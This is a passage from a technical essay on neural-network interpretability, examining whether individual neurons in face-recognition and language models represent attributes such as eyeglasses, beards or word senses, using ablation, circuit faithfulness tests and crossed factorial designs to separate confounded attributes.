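The detector did much worse in later evaluations. Carlini's *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (2019) reported that it detected 0% of untargeted adversarial images, which are altered to produce any wrong name rather than a particular one. Ma, Ye and Mehnaz tried to reproduce the original results with the published code and settings in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023). They detected 19% of one kind of altered image, where the original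 paper reports 97%, and between 36% and 66% in the five other cases they list, where it reports 85% to 98%.

Ma and colleagues matched all six published figures to the last digit, but only by retuning $\beta$ between settings, using five different values from 8 to 19. A lower $\beta$ strengthens the witnesses more. At 8, a witness three standard deviations above the minimum grows by 46% instead of 20%. They conclude that the published accuracy came from tuning this parameter. Someone running the detector wouldn't know in advance which kind of alteration to tune $\beta$ for.

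They also give no false-alarm rate for the retuned versions. The restored detection rates mean little without one, because a detector that flagged every image would detect 100% of the altered ones. Stronger changes to the copy should produce more disagreements about genuine photographs too.

### Why the detector says little about the witnesses

The detector could fail even if the witness neurons matched their attributes perfectly and VGG-Face relied on them completely. Small changes to the pixels can change the witnesses' activations just as they can change those of other neurons, and strengthening the witnesses would then only reinforce the wrong identification. The failures therefore count against the assumption that a fooled network does not rely on its witnesses, which is separate from the claim that the witnesses match noses and mouths.

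The detector could succeed even if the witnesses were randomly chosen channels. An altered photograph may lie just across the border between two people, so that almost any disturbance of the network changes the name, while a genuine photograph lies further from the border and keeps its name. Feature squeezing also works, though less well, using disturbances that don't involve witnesses.

The low false-alarm rate for strengthening alone is just as ambiguous. The witnesses may support the right answer, so that strengthening them confirms it, or they may hardly affect the answer, so that strengthening them does nothing. Removing the witnesses altogether would distinguish these possibilities.

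### Removing units from image networks

Researchers had been removing units from image networks for some time. They usually do this by ablation, which means fixing a unit's activation at zero or at its average and measuring how the network's performance declines.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether networks depend most on the units that look most meaningful. They scored each unit's class selectivity as

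$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 4 for pictures of dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.6. They then set units to zero one at a time. In a network that read handwritten digits, selectivity and damage were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.095). In a network that classified small photographs, removing the more selective units did less damage (−0.428). In a large network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units was again no worse than removing unselective ones.

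This result is weaker evidence against the importance of eyeglasses neurons than it seems, because the damage was averaged over all classes. Removing a unit that matters only for skiing pictures will barely change the average. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) looked at classes separately and found that single units mattered more for particular classes than random directions in the same layer did. For overall accuracy, their advantage over random directions was small.

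Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) give the clearest demonstration in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They studied a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They removed the 512 units in its last convolutional layer one at a time and ranked them by how much worse the network became at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes. The four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

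| Units in the layer | Ski resort or not (chance is 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Without the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The 20 units are close to necessary for recognising ski resorts, since accuracy is near chance without them, and close to sufficient, since the network does almost as well with no other units in that layer. The pattern held on average across all 365 scenes: removing a scene's 20 most important units reduced accuracy to 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 left it 3.6 points below the intact network's. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on the training photographs and measured the loss of accuracy on others, so the result isn't an artefact of selecting units that happened to matter for the photographs used in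 the test.

They also removed units from a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing 20 tree units eliminated more than half of the tree pixels and left other objects intact, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. This is very direct evidence that units which match a concept also produce it. But the result may not carry over to a face recognition network, which doesn't have to output whether a face has eyeglasses the way a generator has to draw trees.

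Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, raised a different objection, that ablation only tests a network that has already learned to rely on its units. They instead added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised class selectivity. Reducing selectivity made one network more than 2% more accurate. In another, they cut selectivity to a twentieth of its usual level, and accuracy fell by only about 2%. Rewarding selectivity made every network worse. They also found that the selectivity removed from single units had mostly not moved to combinations of units.

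Leavitt and Morcos show that a network can do its job without selective units, which rules out the argument that it must contain them to work. But a normally trained network that has such units may still depend on them, as the ski resort network did.

Their point about redundancy applies to single-neuron tests. If ten neurons carry the same information, removing any one of them does little harm, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the information doesn't matter. This may happen in face networks. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, studied a face-trained network with the same design as VGG-Face, using ten photographs each of 50 celebrities. Some units responded to one celebrity and others to several. Removing all the units of either type left recognition largely intact. Removing the single-celebrity units did about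 as much damage as removing a random 10% of all units. Wang and colleagues infer that the two types can substitute for each other. However, they seem to have measured recognition with a separate classifier fitted to each layer, and such a classifier could learn to compensate for the missing units in a way that the network itself could not.

Groups of units that respond to faces in general give more consistent results. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* finds that removing groups of similarly tuned units produces predictable deficits. After the face units were removed, recognition tended to fall more for pictures that had activated them more strongly (a correlation of −0.61 between activation and change in recognition). AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic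 Multimodal Model*, trained a model so that neighbouring units respond to similar things, and found that driving or suppressing a cluster selectively biases or impairs what the model perceives. These experiments separate faces from houses or tools, which is a much coarser distinction than separating a face with glasses from the same face without them.

### Circuits of about a hundred neurons

Most of the recent work on necessity and sufficiency concerns language models, where *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* gives the two ideas exact definitions. Its main test is subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is". Let $m$ be the gap between the scores that the model gives the right and the wrong verb. For a set of neurons $C$, called a circuit,

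$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{only } C) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{all}) - m(\text{none})}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\text{all but } C) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{all}) - m(\text{none})}.$$

"Only $C$" means that every other neuron under study stays fixed at its average activation, whatever the sentence. Faithfulness measures whether the circuit is sufficient, and completeness measures whether it is necessary, with a lower score being better despite the name. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the neurons' whole effect on the gap by itself, and a completeness of 0, because none of that effect remains without it. If the gap is 4 in the intact model and 0 with all the neurons fixed, a circuit that produces a gap of 3.6 alone and leaves a gap of 0.4 when removed has a faithfulness of 0.9 and a completeness of 0.1.

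About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. The researchers found these neurons by estimating how much each one contributes to $m$ and keeping those that contributed most. Measuring neurons right after the nonlinear step, instead of after the layer had mixed its outputs together, shrank the circuits about a hundredfold. A better method of estimating contributions also helped make them smaller.

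The researchers then looked at questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Of 257 neurons with high contributions on this question, the researchers picked 23 whose existing descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including a "Texas" group and a "say a capital" group. Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the Texas group, for instance, the model named the capital of a different state.

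Changing the activation of just one neuron in the "say a capital" group, anywhere from zero to double, could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* had found no such case, so single neurons seem to matter for some tasks and not for others. The neurons in the remaining group, "state", had sensible descriptions and high estimated contributions, but steering them didn't change the top answer.

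### Six neurons for the word after "an"

The research on agreement circuits started from a task that people had chosen. Shilov and colleagues instead first found groups of neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses together, and only then investigated what the groups do.

They ran 10 million pieces of text through the model and scored every neuron's influence on the most likely next word $\hat{y}$:

$$a_j(x) = \left| h_j(x) \, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y} \mid x)}{\partial h_j(x)} \right|.$$

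Here $h_j(x)$ is the neuron's activation, and the derivative measures how much the word's log-probability would change if the activation moved slightly. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.3 scores 0.6. A very active neuron scores zero if the prediction doesn't depend on it. Accuracy scores for eyeglasses neurons don't measure this dependence. The researchers kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer for each text.

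Next, Shilov and colleagues built a graph, linking two neurons if they appeared together in these lists much more often than their individual frequencies would predict. If two neurons each appear for 1% of the texts, they would appear together by chance about 1,000 times in 10 million texts, give or take about 30, so 2,000 joint appearances would be very strong evidence of a link. The researchers then used an algorithm to divide the graph into densely connected communities, running it at six levels of detail. They set aside 17 neurons that were influential almost everywhere and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

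They tested the communities on new texts. Each test compares the model's original probabilities for the next word, $p$, with the probabilities $q$ after an intervention, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_w p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

The divergence is 0 if nothing changes. For a model that was certain of the next word, a divergence of 0.2 means that the word's probability falls to 82%, and 0.7 means that it falls to 50%. A community explains a text, within a chosen set of layers, if it passes three tests:

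- Removing the community's neurons from those layers gives a divergence of at least 0.7, so the community is necessary.
- Removing all the other neurons in those layers, except the ones that are almost always influential, gives a divergence of at most 0.2, so the community is sufficient.
- Removing the community and the others together gives a divergence of at least 0.7, so the layers matter at all.

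Without the third test, any community would look sufficient in a layer that contributes nothing to the prediction.

The community that promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an" has one neuron in each of six layers. On 8,000 texts that end in "an", removing these six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping them and four of the always-influential neurons, but removing the other 86,000 or so in those layers, gave a median of 0.053. Removing six random neurons changed almost nothing. In the intact model, the most likely next word had an average probability of 0.57. Removing the six neurons changed that probability by 0.42 on average, while removing the roughly 86,000 others changed it by only 0.08.

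Oddly, removing only the six neurons did more damage than removing them and nearly everything else in their layers, which gave a median of 3.15. My guess is that some of the other neurons push the network towards other words, and the six normally outweigh them.

The six neurons are also largely interchangeable. Shilov and colleagues tried all 64 combinations of them on 100 texts, with the other neurons in those layers removed.

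| Neurons kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only the strongest (in layer 14) | 0.68 |
| The strongest and one in layer 5 | 0.07 |
| All except those two | 0.65 |
| None | 4.56 |

Someone who removed these neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters, even the one that can do most of the task on its own. The researchers call this redundant voting. Other communities work differently. For example, in one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

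Some community explained at least one layer's contribution for 10.3% of new texts. That share falls to 8.7% for at least four layers together and 3.3% for at least twelve. Some of the 10.3% is luck, because the researchers tried thousands of communities and many sets of layers on each text. When they shuffled neurons between communities, the resulting groups still explained about 3%. The explanations are also partial, because the neurons in all the other layers keep working during the tests, and so does attention, the mechanism that brings in information from earlier words.

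The communities that pass are mostly simple. Of those the researchers classified, 42.3% involve common phrases such as "each other", and 19.5% suppress one particular word. Only 9.0% concern a topic, such as football or abstract algebra, which is the category closest to an attribute. The researchers looked only at the last position in each text, and their algorithm assigns each neuron to only one community at a time, so it would have missed some groups.

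This is good evidence that small groups of neurons can be both necessary and sufficient for something a person can name. It gives less reason to expect that someone who starts from a list of human attributes will find a group for each.

### What an intervention can establish

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse: that a network represents some information, meaning that an observer can read it from the activations; that the network uses that information; and that a particular neuron has a particular role in using it. Reading an attribute from a neuron supports only the first claim. An intervention can support the second by showing that the output depends on the neuron, but the same effect is usually compatible with several roles for that neuron.

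If setting a face network's eyeglasses neuron to zero makes the network worse at recognising people, the network may have been using glasses as a cue to identity. Or the neuron may have made later layers rely less on the area around the eyes when glasses cover it. A third possibility is that zero is an unusual value for that neuron and disrupted the later layers. Hu and colleagues give an example of this last problem from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts their singing at once, but the singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region, which suggests that the sudden change had disturbed other circuits.

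Interventions can also mislead in the opposite direction, because the rest of the system may compensate. In mice preparing a movement, activity in one half of a motor area recovers after researchers briefly silence it, but doesn't recover in time if they silence both halves. The "an" neurons behave in much the same way.

Necessity and sufficiency can therefore come apart. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) selected between 53 and 92 of a language model's 9,216 neurons for telling human from machine-written text. Copying these neurons' values from one text into another flipped a classifier's verdict on human texts 10 to 16 times as often as copying random neurons did. Yet for five of the six text generators, fixing the same neurons at their averages lowered accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points, no more than for random neurons. The classifier could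 read the same information from thousands of others. (It was also a separate classifier reading the model's activations, so the experiment doesn't show that the language model itself uses these neurons for anything.)

Researchers still need to intervene on the neurons or latents with the strongest match to learn how much they affect the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) warns that a stronger association need not mean a larger effect, and contrasts the top-ranked latent for a task with the one ranked 23rd of 39. A discovery score ranks latents but doesn't predict how much a specified change will move the output.

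### A test for eyeglasses

Copying values between photographs could show fairly directly whether a face network depends on its eyeglasses neurons. Take a photograph of somebody without glasses and an edited version with them. Let $t_0$ and $t_1$ be the two face templates. Then run the photograph without glasses again, give a chosen set of neurons $N$ the activations they had in the edited version, and call the resulting template $t_N$. The share of the glasses' effect that passes through these neurons is

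$$s_N = \frac{(t_N - t_0) \cdot (t_1 - t_0)}{\lVert t_1 - t_0 \rVert^2}.$$

If the neurons carry the whole effect, $s_N$ is 1, and if they carry none, it is 0. This tests sufficiency. For necessity, one would start from the photograph with glasses, give the same neurons their values from the photograph without them, and measure how much of the effect disappears. Because all the values come from real activations for nearly the same picture, they are less likely to throw later layers off than zeros would be. In VGG-Face, copying an entire layer always gives exactly 1, so the question is how few neurons come close. (*SCOUT*'s pushes along latents can't answer it, because they change the template after the network has finished.)

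A score means little without comparisons. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), which studies a network for particle physics, gives sensible rules for making them. A latent that correlates with a concept is only a candidate. It is validated if it passes tests on new data against matched controls. It is causal if, in addition, changing it has a large enough effect on a particular output, and that effect is specific to the concept and larger than the effect of making the same change to latents that fire equally often. For eyeglasses, the controls would be neurons from the same layers that are about as active as the eyeglasses neurons, with values copied from the same photographs.

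Specificity must be measured separately. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes RAVEL, a benchmark that does this for facts about cities. A set of latents scores higher if removing them changes the model's answer about, for example, a city's country, and also if the answer about its language stays the same. The equivalent test here would check that copying the eyeglasses neurons doesn't also move the template in the direction that a hat moves it.

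Researchers could work out the neurons' role by removing them and checking which people the network stops recognising. If the network uses glasses as a cue to identity, recognition should fall most for people who wear them in every photograph, and might even improve for people who wear them only sometimes. If the neurons instead help later layers allow for the part of the face that glasses cover, removing them should make it harder to match a person with glasses to the same person without. If removing them merely disturbs the network, recognition should also get worse for people who never wear glasses in the photographs. Given what happened with "an", it would be important to remove the neurons in groups as well as one by one.

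Noses are harder to test this way. Glasses don't change who a person appears to be, but a new nose makes the face look like somebody else's, so the template ought to change. Any neuron that helps to tell people apart might contribute to that change, even if it has nothing to do with noses.

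## Can attributes that overlap or occur together be told apart?

Replacing the nose in a photograph of a face changes only that region, but eyeglasses cover the eyes, a beard surrounds the mouth, and nearly everyone with a beard is a man. If the photographs rarely or never show one attribute without the other, a test can confuse the two even when the network keeps them separate.

A NeurIPS reviewer raised the problem of overlap in 2018 by asking Tao and colleagues about eyeglasses and beards. In the published paper, they reply that the detector still worked on altered photographs of people with these features. This doesn't answer the question, because the detector can work without any neuron that represents beards. They also give no separate detection rate for these photographs. Of the attacks they tested, the detector did worst (85%) on one that adds specially patterned eyeglasses to the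 face.

### Witnesses that belong to several attributes

The reviewer also asked how much the witness sets overlap, and the published paper lists the overlaps layer by layer. The table below totals them. The last column, which is not in the paper, estimates how many witnesses random sets of the same sizes would share.

| Pair | Shared witnesses | As a share of the smaller set | Expected by chance |
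|---|---|---|---|
| Left eye and right eye | 25 | 43% | 1.1 |
| Right eye and mouth | 15 | 26% | 1.3 |
| Left eye and nose | 15 | 21% | 1.3 |
| Nose and mouth | 14 | 19% | 1.6 |
| Right eye and nose | 12 | 21% | 1.1 |
| Left eye and mouth | 10 | 14% | 1.6 |

Every pair of attributes shares far more witness neurons than chance would produce, although these four attributes were supposed to be easy to tell apart. Distance on the face explains little of this overlap, since the right eye shares more witnesses with the mouth than the nose does, even though the nose is closer to the mouth.

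Depth explains more. Two sets can share at most as many witnesses as the smaller one contains. Up to conv3_1, the six pairs share 39 of a possible 49. From conv3_2 to pool4 they share 48 of 227, and from conv5_1 onwards only 4 of 64. This is roughly what one would expect if early channels respond to edges and colours, which every part of a face has, and later channels respond to more particular shapes. (There are so few witnesses in the last layers that the absence of sharing there is weak evidence.)

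The only witness in the first layer is a witness for all four attributes, which is possible because the two tests have different cut-offs. Suppose the channel responds to the edges that pasting leaves behind, and changes by 0.5 whenever an edit adds some. If the median change is 0.3 when only the nose is new and 5 when nearly the whole face is new, then 0.5 is above the first median and below the second. The channel would therefore count as a witness for any pasted part, including a patch of cheek. Cutting out a person's own nose and pasting it back would reveal such channels, because this adds edges without changing the nose.

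### When sharing is legitimate

Tao and colleagues expect some overlap, especially for neurons that "model correlations across attributes". This is reasonable for a person's two eyes, which usually have the same colour and similar lids. Representing them separately would do little to help a network, so one neuron may respond to eyes in general. If so, the problem is with the list of attributes, which should have had one entry for both eyes.

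A shared neuron could also represent a relation, such as whether the two eyes match. Swapping one eye at a time can't distinguish these cases, but swapping both can. The numbers here are invented.

| The neuron responds to | Change after swapping the left eye | The right eye | Both, from the same person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye colour, added over both eyes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A mismatch between the eyes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

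The last column shows that one of the two neurons doesn't represent the appearance of either eye, although both look like witnesses for two attributes if you consider only the first two columns. So whether it is a fault for two attributes to share a neuron depends on how the neuron responds when both change together, but Tao and colleagues' procedure changes either one attribute at a time or all the others at once.

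### A "male" neuron that passes a beard test

Attributes that occur together are hard to tell apart even when they occupy different parts of the picture. In an invented collection of 10,000 photographs, 4,000 show men and 6,000 show women. Of the men, 1,600 have beards, and none of the women do. A neuron outputs 1 for every man, bearded or not, and 0 for every woman.

Someone looking for a beard neuron might compare a neuron's responses to faces with and without beards. The neuron fires for all the bearded faces and for 2,400 of the 8,400 others (29%). On a test set with equal numbers of both, it would classify 86% of the faces correctly. That is higher than the 83.4% that Diniz and Schwartz report for their best smiling neuron, so it would look like a credible finding.

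Among the men, the neuron fires for everyone, with or without a beard, so its accuracy is 50%. Testing only men therefore shows that this neuron doesn't detect beards. It can't show that some other neuron does, because a neuron for "bearded man" would behave exactly like a beard neuron on photographs of men, and telling the two apart requires photographs of women with beards.

The full design crosses the two attributes, giving four groups of faces. Let $n_{bs}$ be the neuron's average activation, where $b$ is 1 for a beard and $s$ is 1 for a man. The effect of beards and the interaction are

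$$B = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(n_{11} - n_{01}) + (n_{10} - n_{00})\right], \qquad I = (n_{11} - n_{01}) - (n_{10} - n_{00}).$$

$B$ is the average change in the neuron's activation when a beard is added, and $I$ is how much larger that change is on a man's face than on a woman's. The effect of sex, $S$, is defined like $B$ with the two attributes swapped.

| Neuron | Man, beard | Man, no beard | Woman, beard | Woman, no beard | $B$ | $S$ | $I$ |
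|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Beard | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bearded man | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Real neurons will separate attributes less cleanly. A network can use a beard as evidence that a face is male, so a genuine "male" neuron's activation may rise a little when someone adds a beard to a photograph. The neuron is then sensitive to beards but not specific to them.

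*SCOUT*'s search seems especially prone to this confusion. *SCOUT* compares the photographs that best fit a description with those that fit it worst, and does not report matching the two groups by sex. For "a person with a beard", the first group will be nearly all men, and the second may well be nearly all women, because a clean-shaven man looks more like a bearded man than a woman does. A latent for "male" could then score almost 1, higher than it would if the second group were ordinary unbearded faces. The check on the photographs that activate the latent most strongly would probably reject it, unless those photographs showed mostly bearded men.

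Holding one attribute fixed can show that it explains much of an effect attributed to another. Face recognition makes more errors for women than for men, and many people attributed this to sex. In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) balanced the test photographs of men and women for how much of the face their hair covered. Most of the gap disappeared, for two recognition systems and for photographs of both Caucasians and African-Americans.

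### The price of more attributes

Each extra yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups. With ten faces per group, two attributes require 40 photographs, five require 320 and ten require 10,240. CelebA's 40 attributes would require about 11 trillion.

Instead of testing every combination of attributes, statisticians test a carefully chosen fraction. A design with 44 combinations can estimate the separate effects of 40 attributes, but it assumes that they don't interact. The neuron for bearded men violates that assumption, and neurons like it are the reason for crossing attributes. A sensible compromise is to cross only the pairs that overlap or often occur together, and to keep the other attributes balanced.

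The rarest group usually determines how many photographs are needed. If one photograph in 10,000 shows a woman with a beard, finding ten of them takes about 100,000 photographs, even if the other three groups are easy to fill.

### Shared words and shared meanings

The most thorough use of this design so far is on language. A neuron that responds to both lenders and riversides looks polysemantic. Researchers might attribute this to superposition, but the neuron may simply respond to the word "bank", which names both. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, crossed the two possibilities.

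| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" twice, for a lender | "bank" for a lender and for a riverside |
| Different word | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

Researchers took 407 nouns and verbs from a collection in which people had labeled each word's meaning, and ran pairs of sentences through nine language models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. For each pair, they measured how similar the neurons' activations were at the two words. In all nine models, activations were more similar for one word used with two different meanings than for two synonyms. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms.

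They summarise the difference as a ratio,

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{same word only}} - M_{\text{same meaning only}}}{M_{\text{both}} - M_{\text{neither}}},$$

where $M$ is the average similarity in each group. If sharing a word adds $w$ to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds $m$, this equals $(w-m)/(w+m)$, so the word's part of the total is $(1+R_{\text{lex}})/2$. The ratio of 0.45 for LLaMA-2-70B therefore means that the word accounts for about 72% and the meaning for 28%. In GPT-2 the ratio falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's part falls from 87% to about 65%.

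This arithmetic assumes that the two contributions add up. Ait Hou and Hwa report an interaction below 0.04 in every model and call it small. That bound isn't very reassuring for LLaMA-2-70B, where the whole difference between the two groups is 0.041.

Synonyms, which have similar meanings but different forms, are the scarce cases here, as bearded women are when separating beards from gender. Only 251 of the 407 words had a usable synonym in the collection, which gave about 12,500 pairs, compared with 40,700 in each of the other groups. Ait Hou and Hwa compared words with and without synonyms in the groups where they could, and found no significant difference in behavior. Synonyms also rarely mean exactly the same thing, so the design probably underestimates the contribution of meaning.

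The study also found that fewer than 1% of individual neurons in most models' layers distinguished strongly between two senses of a word. In GPT-2, the researchers separately identified neurons that respond reliably to a particular word, without using information about its senses. Of these neurons, 67.3% hardly distinguished between the senses.

Researchers tested whether the sense-selective neurons matter by replacing the activations of 142 neurons at a time with their averages and measuring the rise in perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts text less well. Replacing the neurons for one group of senses raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with those senses and by 0.10 on the others. Replacing the neurons for the other group raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with that group's senses. This second result is unconvincing because replacing random neurons lowered perplexity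 on the same sentences by 0.64, a slightly larger change.

Larger dictionaries of learned units did not remove the confusion. Between 18% and 36% of the active latents in the sparse autoencoders tested responded alike to both senses of a word, and quadrupling the number of latents made little difference. The paper describes one latent that fires for 232 different ambiguous words as encoding the form of words. This example is weaker than the paper suggests, because the latent also fires on 47.5% of all inputs and so can hardly identify any particular word.

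It remains unclear how much apparent polysemanticity is due to shared wording. About 57% of the input pairs that activated neurons flagged as polysemantic shared a word, but only because the researchers had chosen ambiguous words to begin with. Under their corrected score, between 6.5% and 10.4% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 no longer counted as polysemantic, which they consider a lower bound. The standard measures therefore sometimes mistake shared wording for polysemanticity, but most of the flagged neurons stayed flagged after the correction.

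A similar mistake is easy to make with faces. A neuron for "male" would respond to beards, neckties and short hair, so a researcher who listed these as separate attributes might call it polysemantic.

### Beards and neckties as directions

The confusion also affects researchers who use directions instead of neurons. The usual way to find a direction for beards is to compare the average activations with and without one. In the invented collection, suppose that the layer represents beards along a direction $\mathbf{b}$ and maleness along $\mathbf{m}$, at right angles. Every bearded face is male, but only 29% of the others are, so the comparison gives

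$$\mathbf{b} + 0.71\,\mathbf{m}.$$

Moving a template along this direction would add a beard and also make the face more masculine. Restricting the comparison to men would give $\mathbf{b}$ exactly.

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found this problem in networks trained on CelebA, where the directions for beards and neckties were similar because both mostly occur in pictures of men. When they shifted an image generator's internal code along the necktie direction, it added a necktie but also a moustache and eyeglasses. They adjusted all the directions together, penalizing any pair that was not at right angles. The same shift then added the necktie with much less change to anything else.

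They also tested a known shortcut by stamping a date on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a network would learn to rely on the date. They often added a white box to the photographs that had a date. Removing the original date direction reduced the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs, while removing the adjusted direction made the network ignore the date and kept that accuracy high.

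In the invented example, the adjustment would work quite well because the example assumed that the true directions were at right angles. The comparisons for beards and for maleness give directions 33 degrees apart, and rotating both equally until they are 90 degrees apart leaves each about 7 degrees from its true direction. If a network really represents beards partly as evidence of maleness, the adjustment would impose a separation that the network doesn't make. A mild penalty slightly improved how well the directions separated faces with and without each attribute, but a strong one made it much worse. Even in a successful run, the direction for "young" lost accuracy while the one for "pale skin" gained. Right angles are therefore useful for editing, but they don't show that the network keeps the attributes separate.

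### Generating faces that differ in one attribute

Image generators can fill the groups that real photographs leave empty. Leroy and colleagues used one called GAN-Control to make more than 120,000 faces, varying head angle, age, hair colour, lighting or expression one at a time. They also made simple edits to brightness, hue and image quality.

For each face, they worked out the direction in which its template moves when an attribute changes slightly, and scaled it to length 1. Calling this direction $v_a(e)$ for attribute $a$ and template $e$, they then compared nearby templates $e$ and $e'$ of the same person by averaging

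$$1 - v_a(e) \cdot v_a(e').$$

The result is 0 if the attribute always moves the template in the same direction, and 1 if the movements are at right angles on average. Low values mean the attribute has a consistent direction, at least for one person. Head angle and age had the lowest values, and lighting and contrast had some of the highest. So a search for a single direction is more likely to succeed for age than for lighting.

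Leroy and colleagues then trained copies of two networks further, each on faces that varied in only one attribute. Each copy became most consistent at ignoring the attribute it was trained on, but the training also affected how it handled other attributes. Training on age or brightness, for example, could help a network with hair colour more than with head angle. They describe the result as "not completely disentangled". This overlap could come from the networks, or from a generator that learned about ageing from photographs in which older people have grey hair.

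Leroy and colleagues did not vary beards or eyeglasses in these generated faces, but other researchers have included beards. *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection* (2025) generated four faces for each of a set of attribute combinations to find out which attributes mislead programs that detect artificial faces. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead selected from 100,000 synthetic faces, matching those with and without a visible beard (one covering at least 256 pixels) on the other attributes in its list. Matching controls only for the listed attributes, so the list would have to include sex.

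Editing real photographs keeps more of the original. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) changes a person's apparent race and gender while instructing the editing program to preserve the pose, clothing, expression, approximate age and background. But an instruction to make a bearded man's face female would presumably also remove the beard. *AlignFace* (2026) edits facial attributes to study which faces people find similar. It avoids confounding by leaving out photographs with eyeglasses or heavy facial hair, the two attributes the reviewer asked about in 2018.

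### What would settle the question

A direct test would start with 200 faces, half of them men, and produce four versions of each, combining a beard or no beard with masculine or feminine features. People who don't know the test's purpose would check that each version shows the intended attributes and that nothing else has changed. Sham edits, which remove a beard and put the same one back, would show how much of a neuron's response comes from the editing. The researchers would then calculate $B$, $S$ and $I$ for every neuron and compare them with the neuron's ordinary variation, much as Wilam does with matched sets of code.

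A neuron with a large $B$ and small $S$ and $I$ would represent beards. If no neuron qualified, the researchers could train a classifier on the whole layer, using equal numbers of faces from all four groups, and test it on new faces. If it recognised beards equally well on men and women, the layer would separate the attributes along a direction but not in any single neuron. If it failed on women, the layer might have merged the two attributes.

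Some attributes can't be shown in every combination. Changing the eyes behind dark sunglasses changes nothing in the picture, so a perfect eye neuron should respond to new eyes only when the lenses are clear. This interaction between eyes and sunglasses reflects what is visible and isn't a flaw in the neuron.

The network's neurons may also behave oddly on bearded women simply because it has hardly ever processed one. Eyeglasses and age are a useful comparison, because older people wear glasses more often but all four combinations of age and glasses are common. If real photographs and generated faces produced the same result for that pair, the result for beards from generated faces would be easier to trust.

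Finding out why a network merges two attributes requires control over its training. Erogullari and colleagues did something close to this with artificial birds, giving a particular tail to 70% of the birds with a certain beak. A similar experiment with faces would train one network on synthetic people among whom only men have beards, and another on people among whom beards are equally common in both sexes. If only the second network developed a beard neuron that passed the test, the merging would come from the training images, which would not have required the first network to tell the two attributes apart.
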